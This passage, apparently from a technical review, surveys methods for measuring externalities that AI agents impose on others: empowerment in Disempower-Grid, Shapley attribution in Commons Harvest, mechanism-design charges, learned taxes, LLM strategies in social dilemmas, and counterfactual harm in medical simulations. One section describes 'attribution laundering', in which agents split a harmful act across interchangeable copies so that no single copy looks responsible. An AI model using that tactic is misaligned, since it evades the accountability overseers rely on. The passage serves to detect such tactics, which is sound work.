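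| What the assistant lets the person control | Possible histories | Empowerment | Goals the person can attain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven switches that affect none of the goals | 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 | 9 bits | None |
| Progress towards the goals | 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 | 3.70 bits | All four |

With the switches, the person can flip one of the seven or none at each step. In the second row, the person reaches one of four goals at one of three steps, or reaches none. An evaluator who measured only empowerment would conclude that replacing the second assistant with the first had benefited the person by 5.3 bits.

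Such extreme cases require many controllable things that nobody cares about, and a 5 × 5 grid has few. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal. They ranked the states in each environment by empowerment and by a quantity that rises with the chance of attaining goals. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Even under these conditions, which favour agreement, empowerment is only a rough guide to whether a person can get what they want.

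Empowerment also covers only what the evaluator records, which in the published procedure is the agent's position. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants built for one person, describes other kinds of harm. People who shared an account with an assistant deleted their histories or stopped using it because others could read what they had asked. An evaluator would have to include such choices in the state before their loss could be measured in bits.

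### Giving the bystander a share of the objective

The simplest remedy is joint empowerment, in which the assistant maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. It mostly worked in the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, although the researchers had expected it to fail. In about half of these layouts, the bystander's empowerment rose during training and ended about 2% above its level beside a random assistant. In the others, it ended 0.6% below that level, which was too small a difference to distinguish from zero.

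Across the 106 layouts, the user's reward was significantly lower with joint empowerment than with an assistant that served the user alone, while the bystander's was significantly higher. In the original hallway layout, both humans did better with joint empowerment than with a random assistant. Joint empowerment therefore helped both humans relative to a random assistant but harmed the user relative to the assistant it would replace. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on whose assistant it is. Somebody who buys a robot for a disabled parent may not accept one that gives equal weight to other people in the corridor, though those people might insist on it.

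Equal weights don't rule out harm. Because bits are logarithms, the sum rewards proportional gains. If an assistant can raise the user from two reachable cells to eight by cutting the bystander from four to two, the user gains 2 bits, the bystander loses 1, and the joint objective favours the move. Heitzig and Potham propose an aggregate that gives more weight to people with less power. With I_h for the power of person *h*, measured by the goals they can attain, it is

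P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ I_h),

where a larger ξ means a stronger aversion to inequality. Take ξ = 1. If the user and the bystander have 1 bit each, P = −log₂(½ + ½) = 0. If the bystander has 0 bits, P is below zero however much power the user has. An assistant that follows this rule would never reduce the bystander to nothing when it could leave both with 1 bit, whereas one that maximises the sum would do so for any user gain above 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms and work through stylised situations, and they leave experiments to a companion paper.

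Both objectives require the assistant to know what every bystander could do, and Heitzig and Potham's also requires a model of how people pursue their possible goals. The Disempower-Grid researchers doubt that this is realistic when there are many bystanders. In some layouts, a tiny weight on the bystander's empowerment might be enough. If stepping aside helps the user as much as blocking the hallway does, that weight would lead the assistant to step aside, with almost no loss to the user. The published comparison tests only a weight of zero and a weight equal to the user's, so it doesn't show how much of the user's loss was necessary.

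## Shared resources: harm that removing one agent does not reveal

Replacing the assistant in Disempower-Grid reveals its effect because nobody else on the grid would have pushed the same box. With a shared resource, other agents may do the same damage anyway. If ten programs overload a website, any nine of them may be enough to overload it, in which case removing one makes no difference. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a real case in which programs collecting training data for language models knocked some small code-hosting sites offline. An evaluator who removed such programs one at a time might conclude that each was harmless.

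### Commons Harvest

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced a game that Melting Pot later included as Commons Harvest. In each 1,000-step run, players move around a grid and earn reward by collecting apples. Whether an apple grows back depends on how many other apples are nearby.

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth at each step |
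|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| 5 or more | 10% |

A missing apple takes about 10 steps to grow back in a full patch and about 100 in a nearly bare one, and a bare patch stays bare until the run ends. A player who takes the first few apples therefore does the others little harm, but one who takes the last apple deprives them of everything the patch would still have produced. A game log would record who took that last apple, but if that player had left it, a neighbour would probably have taken it a moment later.

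Players can also fire a beam that removes another player from the game for 25 steps. Firing it earns no direct reward, and the player who is hit loses only those 25 steps.

Each player learned separately to maximise its own harvest. A player alone on a map learned to harvest sustainably, but groups went through three phases. For about 900 training runs, the players wandered and apples stayed plentiful. Then they learned to harvest efficiently and stripped the whole map about halfway through each run. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as at the start of training, when they acted at random. From about the 1,500th run, the players learned to shoot each other. This left fewer of them harvesting at any moment, and the total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level.

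### Four measures of the group

Perolat and colleagues introduced four measures of the whole group because each player's reward doesn't show why the harvest collapsed. In these measures, N is the number of players, T is the number of steps and R_i is player *i*'s total reward.

- Total return, which they also call efficiency, is E[Σ_i R_i] / T, the reward that all players together collect per step.
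- Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient of the players' total rewards, calculated as in Melting Pot but over all players.
- Sustainability is E[(1/N) Σ_i t_i], where t_i is the average step at which player *i* collects its apples.
- Peace is E[NT − Z] / T, where Z adds up the steps that all players spend removed from the game. It gives the average number of players still active.

The total return includes the focal agent's own harvest, so an evaluator has to subtract that harvest from both runs to find the effect on the others.

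The equality measure doesn't show whether a player took apples from others or simply found more. On maps whose regions had only one entrance, the first player to learn to keep others out of a region got most of the reward. The others eventually caught up on one such map, but they never did on a map with one richer region. Equality scores reflected the gap in both cases, but didn't show that it came from keeping other players out.

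Sustainability indicates when the resource ran out. It is about 500 if the players harvest evenly for the whole run, and at most about 250 if they strip the map by step 500. But t_i records when player *i* ate, which may depend little on what that player did to the patch. For example, a player who is shot early and eats only later raises the average.

Peace is calculated from the time victims lose, regardless of who fired. A lower value doesn't necessarily mean the group is worse off, because in the third phase peace fell while total return and sustainability rose. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the players often used up the apples before a run ended.

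Even replacing one policy and computing the measures again doesn't reveal its harm if the other players would have caused the same damage.

### Eight harvesters and one patch

Suppose a patch holds 56 apples. Eight greedy harvesters arrive first, and a group of foragers comes later to live on what grows back. A single harvester would take 20 apples and leave enough for the patch to recover, but two or more would strip it and share the 56 apples equally.

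| Harvesters present | Each harvester gets | All harvesters | Foragers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 56 | 0 | 56 |
| 7 | 8 | 56 | 0 | 56 |
| 2 | 28 | 56 | 0 | 56 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 100 | 100 |

If an evaluator removes any one of the eight harvesters, the foragers still get nothing, so each harvester's externality on them is zero. Yet the eight together deprive the foragers of 100 apples. As Perolat and colleagues point out, even a player who understood the problem could not change the outcome by harvesting less on its own.

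Removing one harvester reveals the competition for the first 56 apples, but not the destruction of the patch. Without that harvester, the seven others get 8 apples each instead of 7, so the externality on them is −7 in total. The removed harvester had gained those 7 apples, so the total is 56 in both cases.

Removing all eight harvesters at once reveals the full loss of 100. Melting Pot's universalization mode also evaluates the whole group, since it fills every position with one policy. A group comparison is right if one developer supplies all eight harvesters, because changing the policy changes every copy. If the developer supplies only six, removing them would still leave two harvesters, enough to strip the patch. If eight developers supply one harvester each, the group comparison measures their combined harm but does not determine how to divide it among them.

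### Averaging over orders of removal

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a joint result among the agents that produce it. Let v(S) be the number of apples the foragers gain when an evaluator removes the set S of harvesters. Here v(S) is 100 if S contains at least seven of the eight harvesters and 0 otherwise. If the evaluator removes the harvesters one by one, only the seventh removal adds to the foragers' gain, because it saves the patch. A harvester's Shapley value is the gain added by its removal, averaged over all possible orders. Each harvester comes seventh in one-eighth of the orders, so its Shapley value is 100/8 = 12.5 apples.

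For *n* agents, the general formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain agent *i*. In the example, only sets of six other harvesters contribute. There are seven of these, each with a weight of 6! × 1! / 8! = 1/56, which again gives 7 × (1/56) × 100 = 12.5.

The Shapley value can also identify a harmless agent. Suppose one of the eight harvesters takes so little that it never contributes to stripping the patch. Removing any one of the eight still changes nothing for the foragers, so all eight appear harmless when agents are removed one at a time. The Shapley value is 0 for the harvester that takes little and 100/7, or about 14.3, for each of the others.

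These shares always add up to the whole harm, but they don't predict what an intervention would achieve. Removing one harvester with a share of 12.5, or even four of them, gains the foragers nothing. The calculation also requires much more computation as the group grows. Eight agents form 256 possible sets and 64 agents form more than 10¹⁹, so an evaluator has to sample random orders for large groups.

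### Testing every mix of policies

If the agents are interchangeable, only their number matters, and eight harvesters need nine tests instead of 256. Perolat and colleagues used this shortcut to draw Schelling diagrams. Every player follows one of two policies, and the diagram plots the average return under each policy against the number of players following the first. Each step along a curve shows how the average return under that policy changes when one more of the other players switches policy. A similar curve for the foragers would stay flat as the number of harvesters fell from eight to two, then jump to 100 at one. The flat stretch would show that the harvesters' effects are redundant.

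In one experiment, each player's policy was either to use the beam or not to use it. After 3,000 training runs, beam users earned more than non-users in every mix of the two, so each player had a reason to use the beam. But the average return was highest when seven players didn't use it.

The externality depended on the mix of beam users and non-users and on which players were affected. When more than five players were non-users, turning one more beam user into a non-user helped the remaining beam users but harmed the other non-users. After only 500 training runs, the same switch lowered everyone's return. Testing a single replacement in a single mix would have revealed only one of these effects.

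### How much harm can be averted one agent at a time

Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose a number that reveals redundancy after an incident. It is part of a design for investigating harm done by groups of AI agents. The investigators replay the recorded incident with one agent silenced and the others free to react, repeat this for each agent, and then silence all of them together. With v(S) now standing for the drop in the probability of harm when the set S is silent, the "synergy residual" is

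ρ = [v(all agents) − Σ_i v({i})] / v(all agents).

For the harm to the foragers, v is 1 for all eight harvesters together and 0 for each one alone, so ρ = (1 − 0)/1 = 1. But in a chain of three agents where each does a necessary part of the damage, silencing any one averts the harm. There, v is 1 for each one alone as well as for all three together, so ρ = (1 − 3)/1 = −2.

Sardianos and colleagues are concerned that agents could deliberately evade blame by spreading a harmful act over many interchangeable copies until no single copy makes a difference, which the paper calls "attribution laundering". In an ordinary test that removes one agent at a time, each copy would look innocent, but a value of ρ near 1 is evidence that the combination of agents caused the harm. The paper uses the Shapley value to divide the harm among the agents.

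A value in the middle of the range is harder to interpret because different patterns of harm can produce it. Suppose the foragers also depend on a second patch, worth another 100 apples, which dies only if two particular harvesters both work on it. Removing all eight harvesters gains the foragers 200 apples. Removing either of the two that work on the second patch gains 100, so the gains from single removals add up to 200 and ρ is 0, even though no single removal saves the first patch. ρ would also be 0 if two harvesters had each destroyed one patch unaided, in which case single removals would reveal all of the harm.

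Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is uncalibrated and that no one has studied how it behaves on such mixtures. They also expect a simplified indicator, meant to run during operation, to raise false alarms because engineers often add interchangeable agents for reliability. The paper describes a design and reports no experiments.

### Charging agents for the harm they cause

Economists often propose to correct an externality by charging for it. To apply the Clarke pivot rule, which charges an agent for what its presence costs the others, to learning agents, Ng and colleagues add a central mechanism that repeats three operations at every step:

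1. Each agent *i* reports a value v_i(a) for every joint action *a*, meaning every combination of what all the agents might do.
2. The mechanism selects the joint action a* with the highest total reported value, and the agents carry it out.
3. Each agent receives its reward from the environment and pays max_a Σ_(j≠i) v_j(a) − Σ_(j≠i) v_j(a*).

An agent should report its expected future reward minus its expected future charges. Ng and colleagues prove that an agent does best by reporting this value honestly, provided the others do so too. The proof assumes that every agent knows how the environment works, and the paper surveys learning methods that could approximate this knowledge.

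This mechanism works even when agents are redundant, because it chooses everyone's actions together. In the harvester example, it would send only one harvester to the patch, so the patch would survive and the total would be 120. If that harvester were absent, another would take its place, and the remaining agents would still get 120 between them. With it present, the other agents get only the foragers' 100, so the harvester pays the difference of 20. The seven idle harvesters pay nothing.

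Without central control, a charge based on the same subtraction works much worse. Suppose all eight harvest and each pays what the others would have gained from its removal. Each pays 7, for the apples it took from the other harvesters. The payments total 56, none of it for the foragers' loss. A harvester that stopped would save 7 in charges and lose 7 apples, so it has no reason to stop.

Central control works only if the agents forecast their values well. Ng and colleagues imagine two agents outside a tunnel that only one can enter, with treasure at the end worth 100 to one agent and 90 to the other. If both report these values, the first agent enters, pays 90 and gains 10. But if the first subtracts the payment it expects and reports 10, while the second still reports 90, the second enters and pays 10, even though it values the treasure less. An agent that plans only 50 steps ahead would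 report 0 for treasure 100 steps away. For the same reason, foragers who didn't look ahead to the regrowth would report no loss from a stripped patch, and the harvesters would pay nothing.

Agents can also bargain directly instead of facing a central charge. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) models two learning players, one of which harms the other. In this model, the average welfare loss per round persists without compensation, but shrinks towards zero when the harmed player can pay the other to act differently.

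### A learned tax

Hua and colleagues define the harm that agent *i* causes as

total future reward if everyone acts optimally − total future reward if only agent *i* departs from this.

This includes the agent's own reward, and a positive number means harm. The formula assumes that all the other agents behave well, so their actual behavior can't hide one agent's harm. In the harvester example, the best total is 120, with one harvester at work. If one of the seven that should stay away joins in, the patch dies and the total falls to 56, a loss of 64. By this measure, each of the seven is responsible for a loss of 64, which adds up to 448, although the group loses only 64. A penalty of 64 would deter each of them, but the figures can't be used as shares of the damage.

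As printed, the paper's formula for the adjusted reward adds this loss to the agent's reward, so agents would gain by doing harm. The proofs and the tax used in the experiments subtract the loss instead.

Finding the best joint action is usually too difficult, so LOPT learns a tax instead. A central "tax planner", itself trained by reinforcement learning, observes the environment and everyone's actions. At each step, it sets a tax rate θ_i and an allowance rate δ_i for every agent, whose reward then becomes

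r_i − θ_i r_i + δ_i Σ_j θ_j r_j.

If a harvester earns a reward of 1 and pays 60% in tax, and the planner gives all the revenue to an agent that earned nothing, their rewards become 0.4 and 0.6. The planner can also save revenue for later steps. Its own reward is the sum of all the agents' original rewards, and training penalises it if taxes and allowances don't balance.

Hua and colleagues prove that taxes which maximise this total are "qualitatively equivalent" to the externalities, but the proof leaves out the agents' influence on one another. That influence makes causes redundant. The learned taxes may therefore work as incentives without accurately estimating each agent's harm.

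LOPT was tested in two environments. In one, Escape Room, an agent earns 10 points by leaving through a door, but only if enough others pull a lever, and each agent that pulls loses a point. The best total is 9 with two agents, where one has to pull (10 − 1), and 8 with three, where two have to pull (10 − 2). LOPT reached both totals by taxing the agent that left and rewarding those that pulled.

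Testing one agent at a time can also exaggerate an effect, as it does in the three-agent version. If either of the two lever-pullers stops, the third agent can't leave and loses its 10 points. Each puller therefore has an externality of +10 on that agent, and the two externalities add up to 20 even though the agent gains only 10. The Shapley value would credit each puller with 5.

The other environment was Cleanup, where agents have to remove waste or the apples stop growing. With two agents, LOPT came close to the best possible total, and it also worked with five agents on a larger map. In one five-agent run, one agent became a full-time cleaner, two harvested, and two did both. LOPT taxed the harvesters heavily and gave the cleaner substantial allowances. Hua and colleagues did not test LOPT on Commons Harvest, where a planner would have to tax the last apples in a patch more heavily than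 the first.

### Strategies written by language models

Willis and colleagues studied shared resources in groups of up to 256 players. They asked three language models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. Half the prompts asked for a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic", and half for a selfish one. Each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each of three games. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and players learned how many others had cooperated in the previous round but not which ones.

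The games differ in how well replacing one player reveals its effect. In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it to a pool, which the game doubles and shares equally among all players. With *n* players, one who stops contributing reduces the others' total payoff by 2(n − 1)/n units per round, regardless of what the others do. The loss is 1.5 units in a group of four and 1.97 in a group of 64. Because these effects are additive, testing players one at a time works.

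In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 units if at least half the players contribute. A player's contribution changes what the others receive only when it brings the group exactly to this threshold. If each of the others independently contributes a quarter of the time, this happens in 42% of rounds in a group of four, but in only about one round in 50,000 in a group of 64. In such a round, a player in the larger group who doesn't contribute deprives the other 63 of 126 units in total. In nearly all rounds, replacing that player would show no effect on the others.

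In the common pool game, a restrained player takes half of its equal share of the stock and a greedy one takes the whole share. What is left then regrows, and it returns to full if everyone is restrained. One greedy player among restrained ones lowers the next round's stock by 15.6% in a group of four and by 0.8% in a group of 64. If all the players are greedy in the same round, nothing is left to regrow and the stock never recovers. In a larger group, the effect of one greedy player is therefore easier to miss in noisy results, although the whole group can do just as much damage.

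Willis and colleagues first ran each model's strategies against each other in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, and drew 200 samples for every mix of collective and selfish strategies. They measured the total payoff on a scale from 0% (the worst possible) to 100% (the best possible).

| Game | Claude | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Welfare collapses at about 40% collective strategies | Good even if all are selfish | Welfare collapses at about 40% collective, to nearly the minimum |
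| Collective risk | High from about 40% collective | High from about 50% | High from about 45% |
| Common pool | High at all group sizes if all are collective | Good at every mix in groups of four, but only 50% in groups of 64 even if all are collective | High at all group sizes if all are collective |

In the collective risk game, welfare was highest when about half the strategies were collective. Groups with more collective strategies contributed more than the threshold required, and the excess was wasted.

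Gemini's result in the common pool game shows that an instruction to serve the group doesn't guarantee restraint. Across all possible histories of a seven-round, four-player game, Gemini's collective strategies were restrained only 33% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude's and 67% for GPT's. Good results in small groups did not predict the failure in large ones.

The second experiment simulated 512 users who could change their model and attitude. In each generation, the users played four games in random groups. Each user then compared payoffs with another user and was more likely to copy the other's choice if that choice had earned more. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, across 100 repetitions.

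| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selfish strategies dominated all three games in the larger groups. In collective risk, the worst possible result is a group that misses the threshold by one contribution, so 64 players who never contributed would score 24% on this scale. The 23% for collective risk therefore does not show that groups did better there than in public goods, where the figure was 4%.

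Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to chance differences between those groups. Some groups of four consist entirely of collective users, who do well together, and other users copy them. Groups of 64 have roughly the same mix of users, so a selfish user nearly always earns more than the collective users in its group. The results depended on how strongly users favoured higher payoffs, but larger groups remained at greater risk. The simulation leaves out communication, brand loyalty and the cost of switching, so it doesn't predict how quickly real users would change.

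The published welfare figures are group totals, which combine the selfish players' gains with the collective players' losses. The simulations already calculate every player's payoff, so plotting the payoffs of selfish and collective players separately, as in a Schelling diagram, would show how much the collective players lose each time a selfish strategy replaces a collective one.

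## Medical simulations: harm that passes through another agent's response

An externality is an average over many runs, and evaluators often also average it over co-residents. A value of zero can mean that the focal policy affected nobody, or that some gained as much as others lost. The average also doesn't show whether the policy harmed someone directly or only because another agent reacted to it. Researchers have studied both problems with medical examples, in which everyone's decisions affect one patient.

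### Equal recovery rates, unequal harm

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover by themselves. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments have a recovery rate of 80%, so counting survivors doesn't distinguish them. But treatment 2 kills some patients who would have lived without it, while treatment 1 kills nobody.

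The table shows what happens to 100 patients if natural recovery, response to treatment 1 and a fatal allergy to treatment 2 are independent of one another.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would live untreated, lives | 50 | 40 |
| Would live untreated, dies | 0 | 10 |
| Would die untreated, lives | 30 | 40 |
| Would die untreated, dies | 20 | 10 |

Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 saves 30 patients and kills none, while treatment 2 saves 40 and kills 10. The net gain is 30 in both cases.

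Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action *a* by comparing it with a default action ā, here no treatment. If the patient's outcome after *a* is *y*, and U measures how good an outcome is for the patient, the harm is

h(a, y) = Σ_y* P(ā would have led to y* | a led to y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y)).

The probability takes into account what actually happened to this patient. The maximum leaves out cases where the default would have been worse. Those cases count as benefit, which has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

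Let U be 1 if the patient lives and 0 if not. Of the 20 patients who die after treatment 2, 10 would have lived untreated, so the harm to a patient who dies is 0.5. The harm to a survivor is 0. Over all patients, the expected harm of treatment 2 is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and that of treatment 1 is 0.

Richens and colleagues prove that

expected utility of a − expected utility of ā = expected benefit − expected harm.

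This is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2. Anyone who maximises expected utility therefore accepts any additional harm that comes with an equal additional benefit.

A decision-maker can change that by subtracting a multiple of the expected harm from the expected utility. Richens and colleagues tried this on a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and weighting harm heavily lowered the chosen dose to 17.3 mg. A dose below the optimum could reduce the expected harm by 90% while keeping 98% of the average effect.

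### An externality of zero

If *a* is the focal policy, ā is the reference policy and U is a co-resident's score, the left side of the identity is the externality, so the externality equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. Suppose a co-resident scores 5 in every run beside the reference policy, but beside the focal policy it scores 9 in half of the runs and 1 in the other half. The expected benefit and the expected harm are both 2, so the externality is 0.

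The same cancelling happens between the other agents in an environment. In Byrd's simulated market, the gains of a thousand traders almost offset the heavy losses of ten others in the total.

In a simulator, an evaluator can run both policies on the same seed and average max(0, score with the reference − score with the focal policy). Matching the seeds reduces bias in this average as well as noise. Suppose the focal policy has no effect, and luck gives the co-resident's score a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. With unrelated seeds, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 14.1, and the average of max(0, difference) is 14.1/√(2π) = 5.6. The evaluator would report a harm of 5.6 from a harmless policy, however many runs were averaged. If matched seeds produce a correlation of 0.9, the false harm falls to 1.8, and only a perfect correlation would remove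 it.

Outside a simulator, nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient, so survival rates give only a range for the share of patients whom the treatment kills. If 50% survive untreated and 80% survive treated, that share could be anywhere from 0 to 20%. The range is the same for both treatments, so even a trial that measured survival rates perfectly could not determine the share for either one. That also requires a model of how a person's outcome with treatment relates to their outcome without it.

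Penalising bad or variable outcomes doesn't solve this problem. Richens and colleagues describe an assistant that manages an $80 investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. It can multiply the stake by up to 20, cancel the investment and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant penalised for variance never makes the trade, whatever the size of the penalty, because the trade leaves the market's variance in place and the penalty counts that variance as if the assistant had caused it. An assistant penalised strongly enough for harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, makes the trade.

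Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective that depends only on actions and outcomes can lead to needless harm. For each such objective, there is some change in the environment after which an agent that maximises the objective chooses a needlessly harmful action, even if it is retrained in the changed environment.

### The choice of default action

One objection is that whether a treatment counts as harmful depends on the default action it is compared with. Treatment 1 harms nobody compared with no treatment, but compared with treatment 2 it harms 16 patients in 100, namely those who would die untreated, don't respond to treatment 1 and aren't allergic to treatment 2 (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16). Treatment 2 also harms 16 in 100 compared with treatment 1. Any treatment compared with itself harms nobody, so a doctor could escape blame for following the usual practice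 by declaring it the default.

Richens and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the default and treat the default as part of the question. People usually judge a drug's harm against a placebo, and a doctor's negligence against standard clinical practice. Treatment effects also need a comparison group, and few people consider them meaningless for that reason. This is a good answer to the charge that the definition is arbitrary, but it leaves the ethical judgement to whoever chooses the default, as with the trapped bystander in Disempower-Grid.

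*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) gives a rival definition that uses a default utility, a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. In simple cases, an action is harmful if it leaves the person below that level and another available action would have led to a better outcome. An evaluator using this definition still has to choose a default, but has to justify a level of well-being instead of an action.

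Comparing with a single default also misses redundant causes, as it did with the eight harvesters.

### An AI adviser and a clinician

In many settings, one agent's action harms someone through another agent's decision. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic et al., 2024) studies this in a simulation of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient's state consists of heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level, glucose level and whether the patient has diabetes. In each round, an AI proposes one of eight combinations of antibiotics, mechanical ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). A simulated clinician accepts the proposal or replaces it. The treatment succeeds if the patient is still alive after 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier.

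The researchers gave the AI a slightly wrong model of the patient, in which antibiotics work better and vasopressors worse than they really do. The AI therefore proposes vasopressors less often than the clinician would. A trust level sets how often the clinician overrides the AI, from complete control by the clinician at 0 to blind acceptance of the AI's proposals at 1.

For a recorded run in which the patient died, the total effect of changing one of the AI's proposals is the probability that the patient would then have survived, minus the actual outcome, which is 0. The probability is calculated given everything in the record, with both agents free to respond to the change. Surviving here means not dying at the point where the recorded patient died. A large total effect may arise only because the alternative proposal would have led the clinician to step in, so it doesn't by itself show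 that the AI's original proposal was a mistake.

### Three imagined worlds

The clinician-specific effect measures the part of the effect that passes through the clinician. Calculating it takes three worlds, all with the same luck:

1. The AI makes the alternative proposal, and both agents respond freely from then on. The evaluator notes what the clinician does.
2. The AI makes the proposal it really made, and everything happens as recorded. The evaluator notes what the AI does.
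3. The AI makes its real proposal. After that, the clinician takes the actions from world 1 and the AI takes those from world 2.

The effect is the probability of survival in world 3 minus survival in world 2.

In this invented example, the clinician looks only at the patient's condition.

| World | Round 1 | AI's proposal in round 2 | Clinician in round 2 | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Antibiotics, blood pressure drops | Antibiotics | Overrides with vasopressors | Lives |
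| 2 | Ventilation, patient looks stable | Ventilation | Accepts | Dies |
| 3 | Ventilation, patient looks stable | Ventilation | Overrides with vasopressors | Lives |

The total effect of proposing antibiotics is 1. The clinician-specific effect is also 1, because the clinician's vasopressors save the patient even after ventilation. If the patient had died in world 3, the clinician-specific effect would have been 0.

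There are two ways to change the AI's first proposal, freeze its later proposals as recorded, and let only the clinician respond. Both can give the wrong answer. One also prevents the changed treatment from affecting the patient, so that only the clinician's reaction counts. In the example, the patient then looks stable, the clinician has no reason to step in, and the measured effect is 0 instead of 1.

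The other way lets the changed treatment act on the patient. Suppose antibiotics in round 1 would have cured the patient. The patient then lives in the altered run, so the method attributes an effect of 1 to a clinician who only accepted the AI's proposals. In world 3, the patient receives the recorded treatments throughout and dies, so the effect is correctly 0.

Freezing the AI also makes the clinician react to an adviser that ignores changes in the patient. The three-world method avoids this by taking the clinician's reactions from world 1, where the AI responds freely. The evaluator uses the AI's recorded actions only when calculating the outcome.

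### How much of the effect passes through the other agent

For each trust level, Triantafyllou and colleagues generated 100 runs in which the treatment failed. They tried every alternative action available to either agent and kept the 9,197 with a total effect of at least 0.8. Even at a trust level of 0.6, nearly 40% of the AI's actions in this group had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. For these actions, most of the apparent benefit of a different proposal came from what the clinician would have done next.

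The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose and reached 0 when the clinician accepted every proposal. In that case, the version of the frozen-action method that lets the changed treatment reach the patient still gave a positive effect. The percentages cover only actions that would almost certainly have changed the outcome of a failed run, so they don't measure how often the AI's ordinary proposals have their effect through the clinician.

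A second paper by the same group divides the total effect completely. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024), a clinician accepts ventilation in round 10 and the patient later dies. Overriding the AI with vasopressors would have saved the patient with a probability of 0.82. If both agents had acted from then on as they would have after the override, but the patient had still received ventilation in round 10, the probability would have been 0.374. The division is therefore

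0.82 = 0.374 (through later decisions) + 0.446 (through the patient's condition),

or 45.6% and 54.4%. The two parts add up because the second starts from the situation in which the first ends, as with the placebo trader in the simulated market.

The effects through individual agents don't add up in this way. Across 8,728 actions, the sum of the clinician-specific and AI-specific effects differed from their joint effect by as much as 95%. The paper uses the Shapley value to divide the joint effect between the clinician and the AI. In the example, the paper suggests that the clinician may not be expected to foresee how the AI would have responded, in which case the clinician would bear 73.5% of the blame instead of all of it.

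The same division would apply to a market, where a price cut may hurt a company mainly through its rivals' responses. The total effect still measures how much the person was harmed, since a patient who dies because the AI's proposal misled the clinician is harmed as much as one killed directly by the treatment. How the harm happened matters for deciding whom to blame and which agent to change.

### What "the same luck" means

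All three worlds are supposed to share the same luck, but a record of one run doesn't determine what that luck would have produced after a different action. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore assume noise monotonicity. They model every chance event as a random number *u* that a fixed rule turns into an outcome, and they assume that the possible outcomes have a fixed order and that a larger *u* never leads to an outcome lower in that order, whatever happened before.

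Suppose blood pressure after ventilation is low with probability 0.5, normal with probability 0.3 and high with probability 0.2. After antibiotics, these probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The recorded patient received ventilation and had normal pressure. The table shows what would have happened with antibiotics under two orderings, if *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Assumed order | Values of *u* that fit the record | Pressure after antibiotics |
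|---|---|---|
| Low, normal, high | 0.5 to 0.8 | High for certain |
| Normal, low, high | 0 to 0.3 | Normal for certain |

Both models fit the same probabilities, so no amount of data on treatments and outcomes can distinguish them. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that a model with noise monotonicity can reproduce any set of probabilities in such a simulation. The assumption therefore restricts a model's conclusions about individual cases but not about averages. If the order is known, the assumption gives the agent-specific effect for a recorded run a single correct value, which it would otherwise lack.

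The researchers tested the effect of wrong orders in a simpler environment whose causal model they knew. In it, six agents move through a small network and try to spread out evenly over three end points. The estimates stayed fairly accurate when the figure for how often the agents act at random was off by up to five percentage points, but some wrong orders led to large errors. Reversing the correct order had little effect on accuracy, as one would expect, because it leaves the same outcomes paired with each other.

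The correct order is unknown in the sepsis simulation. Five other randomly chosen sets of orders gave the same trends as trust increased. This is reassuring about the averages, but it doesn't test the assumption of noise monotonicity, because all the sets satisfy it. It also doesn't show that the result for any single patient is right.

With only two outcomes, the assumption can rule out the harm that Richens and colleagues want to measure. Suppose untreated patients recover if *u* is above 0.5, and patients who receive treatment 2 recover if it is above 0.2. Everyone who would have recovered untreated also recovers with treatment 2, so the treatment's harm is 0 instead of 0.1. The model would have to include the allergy as a separate variable to detect the 10 deaths in 100.

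### Replaying a language-model agent with one step changed

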